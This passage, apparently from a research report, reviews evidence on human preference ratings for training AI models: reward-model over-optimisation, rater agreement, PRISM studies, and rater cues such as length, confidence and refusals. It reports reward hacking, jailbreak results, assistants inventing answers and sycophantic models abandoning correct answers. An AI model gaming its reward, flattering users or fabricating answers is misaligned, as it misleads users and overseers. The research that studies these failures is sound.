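A company can also create hidden context by pooling ratings made for different purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. They gave reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful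 answer to ordinary requests. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

They then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, so a wide range indicates conflicting ratings. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the 25% to 13% in their best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This approach doesn't require a record of which raters or instructions the conflict came from. However, it penalizes disputed answers, which makes sense for instructions on building a weapon but would also count against the paragraph about the grant.

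### Measuring over-optimisation

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The problem would not show up in the answers of an assistant that rarely apologises, but training the assistant against that reward model would make it apologise a lot.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple numerical example. An assistant writes a good answer 49% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so a spot check would probably find nothing wrong. But best-of-N selection picks the poor answer whenever it turns up, because it has the highest score. With N =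 1, the average true value is 0.74. With N = 4, it rises to 0.84. With N = 100, the poor answer turns up in 87% of batches and the average falls to 0.47.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models. Paying people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which one this "gold" model scored higher, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

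In both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R roughly followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and
R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-N is given by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting it after seeing all the results.

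Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation, as were those trained on more comparisons, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger assistant gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. The drift penalty kept the assistant closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from that model the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so stopping training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Lambert still holds that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

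Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to extremal failure, in which the reward model misjudges answers unlike any in its training data. Bell-curve noise alone would have slowed the score's rise but not reversed it.

### What later studies add

Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimisation persists in reinforcement learning, DPO and selection at answer time.

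Collecting new ratings on the assistant's latest answers helps more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of rating, reward modelling and training, again with a gold model in place of people. Heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting point after one round, but not after four, provided that each round restarted from the original assistant. When each round instead continued from the previous round's assistant, the assistant often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Results were best when the new ratings were added to all the old ones. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Their models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters for the assistant, so the number of rounds may not carry over to commercial systems.

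Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how much extra ratings help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand to a million comparisons increases the gain by only about 41%. For their smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly either way. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of drift grows only with log M, so a company that optimises harder without collecting many more ratings is likely to overshoot.

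Aouad and colleagues also tested random error by adding noise that changed 33.6% of the choices. The slow upward trend remained, much as one would expect from the arithmetic for misclicks.

None of these simulations can detect a bias that the gold model shares, because the gold model defines what counts as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not between the labels and what people really want. Their gold model, InstructGPT's reward model, learned from human ratings. If the raters scored answers higher for being longer, it probably does too, and the experiment would count longer answers as real improvements. The curves therefore leave out some of the damage that training on real ratings could do. Researchers keep using simulated labels because, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported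 Regularization* (2025) explains, human evaluation is expensive and too slow to score a model throughout training. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

Some evidence comes from people. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, found that heavy training made summaries worse. Lambert also describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their human ratings in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the assistant's score on that model no longer carried over to its score on the other. But both halves came from the same pool of raters, so a bias shared by the whole pool would have affected both reward models and gone unnoticed.

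A better check is to compare the reward with accuracy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) does this for a model trained on legal reasoning, though its proxy reward may not behave like human ratings. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1.

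## Whether raters agree with themselves, with one another and with users

A single rating is weak evidence of how good an answer is if the same rater would judge it differently on another day, or if another rater would disagree. Developers usually publish one percentage for how often raters agree with one another. They rarely test whether raters agree with themselves, and they almost never have raters and users judge the same answers.

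### Percentages and chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into harmful and harmless. Both call 84 harmless and 4 harmful, and they disagree on the other 12, so they agree 88% of the time. But each rater calls only 10 answers harmful. Two people who each picked 10 answers at random would agree on about 82 of the 100, because most answers would be picked by neither.

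Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the raters had been choosing between two answers, and each had picked each side half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 88% agreement would give a κ of 0.76.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) checked their own data in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* by having an independent coder read comments on AI answers and note whether people were asking for shorter or longer answers. The coder agreed with an earlier AI-assisted audit on 96% of 142 judgements, with a kappa of 0.91. The two figures are close because chance alone would have produced agreement only about 55% of the time.

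### How often raters agree with one another

OpenAI and Anthropic published percentages for their early training data. The kappas below assume that raters chose each side equally often.

| Project | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Two raters | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters who produced the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
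| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters who did not | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | A rater and a researcher | 63% | 0.26 |

Anthropic did not report how often two raters agreed with each other, and none of the three projects reported how often raters agreed with their own earlier judgements. Nvidia's agreement figures are scores out of 1, so they can't be compared directly with percentages.

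Agreement depends heavily on how different the answers are. In the summaries project, it ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters and the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters and the easiest pairs. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 65% to 80% of the time, and about 95% of the time when they discussed the pairs. Some of their disagreement must have come from one person noticing things another had missed, although people also defer to each other when they talk.

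Two raters could agree 73% of the time for very different reasons. Raters might share a leaning on every pair, with each of them picking the favoured answer 84% of the time. Or they might all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Adding raters and taking the majority verdict helps where they share a leaning, but not where they choose at random. OpenAI's data suggest a good deal of shared leaning. Taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% or so expected if raters shared a leaning on every pair.

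OpenAI also tried cleaning the data by leaving out the raters who agreed least with others, and by leaving out judgements that raters had made with low confidence. Neither change made the reward model more accurate. The low-confidence judgements were less useful than confident ones, but still had some value.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

Researchers can measure a rater's self-agreement only if the rater has judged the same thing twice, and training datasets rarely include such repeat judgments. PRISM is a partial exception because some participants typed the same message more than once.

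Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. They matched samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies elsewhere. The participants were far more varied than a typical team of raters, but still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

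Participants began by writing instructions for an ideal assistant and scoring how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message in about 50 words. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers to each further message. The 8,011 conversations produced 68,371 scores. Unlike most companies, Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

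Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use these scores to argue that many ratings do not record preferences at all. They place ratings on a range from non-attitudes, through constructed preferences, to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes come from people who have no opinion but have to click something. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever catches their attention, so a change of wording can change the result. Genuine preferences stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues treat misread tasks as a separate failure of measurement.

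PRISM reports 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person scored both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. It also reports that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can hold only if the people who supplied most of the pairs were much more consistent than the typical participant. The reported average gap across all pairs, 23.7 points, is harder to explain. If four-fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, the rest would have to average at least 58 points. So participants did contradict themselves, but it is unclear how often.

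Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases in which the model, message and answer were identical. One person typed "Hello", got a stock greeting in return, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers class 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the next. But the researchers sort cases into these two classes mainly by subject, so their finding that every inconsistency over generic content was a non-attitude is nearly true by definition.

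People's scores can also change without their choices changing. PRISM participants scored several answers side by side, and a person might give the same greeting 50 next to three better answers and 100 next to three failures. A reward model trained on choices learns only from the gap between answers to the same request, so it would be unaffected if all of someone's scores rose or fell by the same amount. Evidence that people reverse their choices when they see the same pair again would make the argument stronger.

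Ghafouri and colleagues also tested PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests they judged equivalent except in wording, with the same people scoring both requests in a pair. In about 71% of cases, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. That person may have had no settled view of such requests (a non-attitude). Or they may have had a firm view but not realised that the second request, which sounds like ordinary engineering, was dangerous. A brief lesson on reactors would fix the misunderstanding but not the lack of a settled view.

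Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.19 points on average. They describe this difference in their abstract as the effect of filtering, but their analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would change the overall average by about half as much.

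This shows that inconsistency doesn't cancel out like random error, at least for judgements of harm, but not that the consistent raters were right. Part of the link may come from the scale. Someone who gives nearly every request 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters would favour that person over someone who draws distinctions and sometimes wavers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would make a better reward model, and OpenAI's experience with summaries suggests it might not.

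*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to PRISM, gives more direct evidence on self-agreement. People talked to four models at once, then both scored and ranked them. Their scores and rankings had the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Across the whole ranking, people contradicted their own scores on roughly one pair in five, even though they gave both within a few minutes and with the conversations still in front of them. OpenAI's raters disagreed with one another on about one pair in four. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a lot of what looks like disagreement between raters may be individual raters being inconsistent.

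### Disagreement as information

Another view is that raters disagree because they care about different things, so a developer who filters out disagreement throws away what the ratings were supposed to capture. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who must apply broad principles that conflict in particular cases. Unless a company ranks its principles, each rater has to rank them. Two careful raters will then disagree predictably, and the pattern of their choices can show which principle each puts first.

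Unlike judges, raters don't give reasons or follow precedent, and their decisions can't be overruled on appeal. Buyl and colleagues analysed two public sets of safety ratings and concluded that raters had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily. Only some disagreement therefore reflects raters' values, and an agreement percentage doesn't show which disagreements do.

Repeating a few questions would help show why raters disagree. If two raters disagree and each gives the same judgement again a week later, they probably want different things. If both change their minds, neither rater's judgements were very informative. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items for this reason, and they accept that stable disagreement deserves to be represented. They also point out that repetition would not reveal when raters interpret a question differently. One rater may take "helpful"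 to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical, and all three could be perfectly consistent. In that case the company should clarify the instructions before it concludes that people's values differ.

Some of the disagreement in PRISM is hard to dismiss as carelessness. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among people who had asked essentially the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Participants also disagreed about what an assistant is for. Nearly everyone wanted it to be factual, fluent and helpful (average importance between 86 and 89 out of 100), but the importance of reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the whole scale.

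The ranking of the 21 models depended on which participants were counted. Llama-7b fell seven places when only participants from Asia were included, Mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa, and Palm-2 fell four among Americans. Rankings also varied by topic, with Zephyr-7b doing well in conversations about controversies and poorly in open ones, and Claude 2 doing the opposite. Some of this movement must be chance, because rankings based on 100 random participants were very unstable among the top ten models.

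Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from their American sample, let each group choose the model it liked best, and checked how much everyone else liked that model. Smaller groups were more likely to choose badly. Groups of 100 men chose worse for Americans as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better than mixed groups for the population overall, but worse for people who were not white. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 people, which is at the small end of this range, although training a model differs from choosing one from a list.

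The model that Americans were most likely to rank first would win only 45% of the time against three others chosen at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so tastes overlap a lot, but no model would be most people's first choice.

### What individual tuning adds

If people want different things, an assistant tuned to each person should please them more than one tuned to everybody. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, the PRISM-X team tested this with 530 of the same participants, from 52 countries. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

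- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, as released;
- the same model trained by DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together;
- the same model trained on those ratings with a short learned code for each participant, which tells it whose taste to follow;
- a Llama model with no extra training, whose instructions included a description of the participant.

After seeing one answer from each model, participants preferred the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the model with the description 17.7%. After a full conversation, they scored the individually tuned model 5.78 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.33 points higher. Individual tuning added only 1.46 points over pooled tuning. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more for a weekly subscription to the individually tuned model than to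 the original, and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

The larger gain supports the use of ratings. Scores that people gave in 2023 to models that are now obsolete still improved a newer model, as judged by the same people two years later. The improvement extended to conversations about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. This would be impossible if the ratings were mostly non-attitudes. Participants' stated wishes also lasted, with 92% agreeing that the instructions they wrote in 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

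But lasting preferences are not necessarily good ones. Much of the improvement came from longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and the pooled model's advantage shrank greatly after controlling for length, though the individually tuned model kept a significant lead. Grading of the conversations by a language model also showed that training on ratings had made the answers more sycophantic, more like a friend's, and more specific. Participants rewarded all three, though specificity counted about twice as much as sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues warn that the sycophancy and friendliness may harm people in the long run, which their experiment was too short to test.

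The small gain from individual tuning could mean that people want nearly the same things, or that a handful of conversations is too few to learn what each person wants. Chen and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation when they reanalysed the original PRISM data. People differed reliably in how much they rewarded length, with an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. The estimates were just as unreliable in simulations where people really did differ by the amount found in the data.

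They then tried to predict which answers people would prefer in conversations held back from the analysis. A model given no information about the individual ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information, the person's comments in other conversations, improved this by 0.13 percentage points. A better statistical model without any personal information improved it by 1.11 points. Six conversations are too few to personalize predictions well, though a company with years of someone's chats might do much better.

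### What people say they want and what they reward

A company could also ask people what they want, as an assistant's settings page does. Chen and colleagues tested how well people's stated preferences match their behaviour, using 29,347 scores that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to opening responses. They compared the scores that one person gave to different responses to the same message, so differences between topics and between generous and harsh scorers don't affect the comparison.

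The researchers devised a measure that a computer could calculate from the text for each of seven qualities in the PRISM survey. The measure for factual and informative answers, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words, and the one for helpfulness compared the answer's meaning with the request. They added five features that the survey had not asked about, including length, formatting and the language of refusals. The figures below show the change in score, in points out of 100, when a feature rose by one standard deviation and the other features, the model and the position on the screen were held fixed.

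| Feature of the answer | In the survey? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

The five features people were not asked about explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven that stood for qualities people said they valued. The people who said they valued a quality most did not, on average, give more weight to its text measure.

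A further test by Chen and colleagues found that people's stated priorities do predict their ratings when the qualities are defined as people perceive them. Instead of measuring the text, for example by counting capital letters to gauge factuality, they used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model's answers were. People who cared more than most about a quality gave higher scores to models that others saw as strong in it. The effect vanished when Chen and colleagues deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. This suggests that people know what they want, and that the text measures probably didn't capture what they mean by words like "factual".

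Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, but the study did not check whether they were. Length may have been a fair guide here, since the models were limited to about 50 words and a slightly longer answer could often include one more useful fact. The result can't be extended to assistants that write a page at a time.

Concrete requests predicted people's scores better than general priorities did. People who asked in their comments for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their scores, even in later conversations. Their general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length. An assistant would learn more about how long its answers should be by asking users about length than by asking whether they value creativity.

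### Whether paid raters stand in for users

OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT appealed to people other than the raters who had helped train it. It hired a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, so most of what the models had learned also applied to new raters.

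This is solid evidence that the results did not depend on one team, but the new raters came from the same contractors as the old ones and did the same paid task. They had not written the requests and had no use for the answers. The test therefore could not have detected a preference shared by all paid raters.

OpenAI's raters were also unrepresentative of the public, as were its customers. Of the 19 raters who answered the company's survey, about three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. For most of the project, the company selected customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The PRISM simulations suggest that hiring raters who match users in age, sex and nationality would help somewhat. But when Chen and colleagues used demographics and experience with AI to help predict individuals' preferences, accuracy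 fell by about half a percentage point. Both results can hold because groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group reveals very little about what that person prefers.

Raters may differ from users more in their situation than in who they are. A user knows what they meant, will act on the answer and has no guidelines to follow. PRISM participants wrote their own messages, which brings them closer to users, but they did so because they were asked for six conversations in a paid study. Kirk and colleagues compared the PRISM participants' ranking of models with one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask whatever they like and vote between two anonymous models. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. But Chatbot Arena visitors asked more about coding, and PRISM participants asked more about politics and culture, so the comparison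 can't show whether the two groups would have disagreed about the same answers.

AI models that simulate users are a cheaper substitute with a similar weakness. They can be right about which model is more popular and still be a poor guide to what a particular person wants. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o received each participant's profile and conversation transcripts and guessed how they had ranked the four models. Its average rankings were almost identical to the human ones, but it identified a given person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, while people repeating their own judgement did so 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its figure fell to 32.3%.

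A simple, direct test of whether raters agree with users would have users choose between two answers to a question they really had, then have paid raters judge the same two answers under the company's usual guidelines. Some of the users would choose again later, because raters can't be expected to match users more often than users match themselves. Hardly any published research does this. InstructGPT compared raters with other raters, and PRISM and PRISM-X had no separate group of raters. A great deal of training depends on the assumption that paid raters prefer the answer the user would have preferred, which is plausible for many requests but almost untested.

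## What raters reward when they cannot check the answer

Raters often can't tell whether an answer is right. Someone with three minutes and no training in tax law can quickly see that an answer is long, well laid out, confident and friendly, and that it agrees with the person asking, but looking up the tax rule takes much longer. Raters therefore rely on cues, meaning visible features that usually go with good answers.

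When raters cannot tell which answer is right, choosing the one that looks more careful is often reasonable. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and spot the mistake in 40% of pairs. In the other 60%, they choose the answer that looks more careful, which is the right one four times in five. The right answer then wins 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 88% of the time. Once the assistant has been trained on these choices, all its answers look careful, so raters who miss the mistake can only guess, and the right answer wins just 70% of the time. If training has also made mistakes harder to spot, so that raters catch only 20% of them, the right answer wins 60% of the time.

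The best-known experiments on cues date from 2023 and used models that developers have since replaced. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports some of those experiments' findings and complicates others.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used RLHF to train a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: people's ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from the website Stack Exchange, and model-generated preferences about conversations. Answers became longer in all three cases. For general questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

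To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards within each group. For general questions, only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at the same length, and the rest came from longer answers. Higher scores at the same length accounted for 27% of the gain for conversations and 53% for technical answers, which were already close to the maximum length before training.

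They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The table shows how often answers beat the starting model's.

| Preferences | Normal RLHF | Reward for length only | Longest of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

These comparisons were made by language models in place of human raters, and the models may favour longer answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers did much worse on two of the three sets. On general questions, the answers picked this way were longer than those from the model trained on length (141 tokens against 118). Training on length must have changed the answers in some other way, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that it made them more descriptive.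 The experiment therefore shows that the reward models were barely more useful than a crude formula, but not that raters care only about length.

The problem came mostly from the reward models. For general questions, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72. Balancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Adding extra training pairs worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 with accuracy at 62.5%, so a reward model can learn to depend less on length without losing accuracy.

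Length still matters in newer analyses, and it was the strongest text feature in the study of PRISM scores. But it may work mainly in combination with other cues. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra pieces of information about each answer in Anthropic's early ratings: its length, whether it looked like a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the request. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, but with all four, the models' scores for picking the preferred answer rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

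### Layout and public voting sites

Chatbot Arena, the public voting site later renamed LMArena, provides a much larger set of choices and uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn visitors' votes into a ranking. Developers advertise their rankings, so they have a reason to find out what voters like. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

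In August 2024 LMArena introduced "style control", which estimates how much layout and length affect votes and removes that effect from the ranking. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …).

Here s is the strength of a model and each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). LMArena fits the strengths and the weights w to all the votes at once, then ranks models by strength alone. It can separate strength from these features because a model's answers vary. If a model tends to win when it writes more than its opponent and lose when it writes less, the fit counts that difference as an effect of length.

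For example, suppose two models are equally strong, but one usually writes answers that are longer by one standard deviation, and the weight for length is 0.25. The model with longer answers wins σ(0.25), or about 56% of votes. This would give it a lead of about 43 points on the site's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Style control would remove that lead, leaving the two models tied. In LMArena's first estimates, length had by far the largest weight of the four features. After the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking and GPT-4o mini fell.

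Style control assumes that a win associated with length is due to style, but a longer answer may win because it contains an extra useful fact. Its four features also leave out emoji, flattery and a confident tone. Style control adjusts only the published ranking, so a developer who trains on the votes will still teach a model whatever habits voters reward.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how far a model could be tailored to LMArena. Meta advertised second place for Llama 4 Maverick, but voters had seen an experimental version adjusted for conversation, not the one people could download. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd. The gap is striking, although the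 two versions may have differed in more than style.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one release. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before Llama 4. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, picking the highest score would inflate the result. If the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

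Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received far more of the site's data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They call this overfitting, but training on real people's requests could also make a model better at answering them. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

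LMArena disputed the paper, replying that any developer could test unreleased models, that testing helped developers find the versions people liked best, and that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so it doesn't measure real votes. The point about ArenaHard is fair. The defence of private testing is weaker, because the critics are worried about developers finding the version people like best. New votes on a released model would correct for a lucky score, but they wouldn't show whether the model had won by being more useful or by being chattier.

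### Confidence

An answer's confidence is harder to measure than its length or layout, and it may do more damage because it can stop raters from noticing mistakes.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of raters score 900 texts for overall quality and another group mark specific errors in them. Most of the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters agreed well about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well about factual errors (0.64), as one would expect when an error takes effort to find.

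To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression of an answer seems to have lowered their rating of its facts.

The researchers then told models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the raters. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Raters found fewer factual errors overall than the researchers did, and missed more of them when the answers were assertive. The cautious answers had fewer factual errors than usual, mainly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters thought they had more.

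Raters' scores for quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. This proves little by itself, because good answers may deserve to sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, but independent fact-checkers would have been more convincing because the researchers knew what they were testing. The paper also reports that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. With so few models, this only weakly suggests that training on ratings was responsible.

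### Invented answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how satisfied people are when an assistant says it doesn't know something and when it makes up an answer. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each question came with a correct answer, a plausible invented one or a refusal, and the participants did not know which answers were invented. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four.

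People were most satisfied with correct answers, rating them about 0.75 points higher than invented ones on a five-point scale. They also rated correct answers 0.82 points higher for accuracy. This is good evidence that approval correlates with truth, even when people have no sources in front of them and the false answers are designed to resemble the true ones.

But people were much less satisfied with refusals than with either kind of answer. A bare refusal scored about 1.2, barely above the minimum, and definite answers scored nearly 2 points more than refusals on average. Nahar and colleagues found that when refusals were rare, a short explanation, such as saying the system had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91. When refusals were more common, the explanation made no significant difference.

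If a developer used these scores as a reward, an assistant that didn't know an answer would score about 1.6 points higher by inventing one than by refusing, even if the invented answer were certain to be wrong. A correct answer would score a further 0.75 points higher. Training would therefore still encourage the assistant to give the correct answer when it knew it, but would also encourage it to invent one rather than refuse when it didn't.

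The participants had not asked the questions and had no use for the answers, so someone deciding whether to mix two medicines might value a refusal more than they did. Participants' overall opinion of the system was also about the same whether it never refused or refused two or four times. A company that asked users about their whole experience might therefore penalise honesty less than one that asked about each answer.

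### Agreement

People may also prefer an answer because it says they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed that five assistants of the time were sycophantic in several ways. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When challenged, they often backed down from correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then looked for the cause in the ratings.

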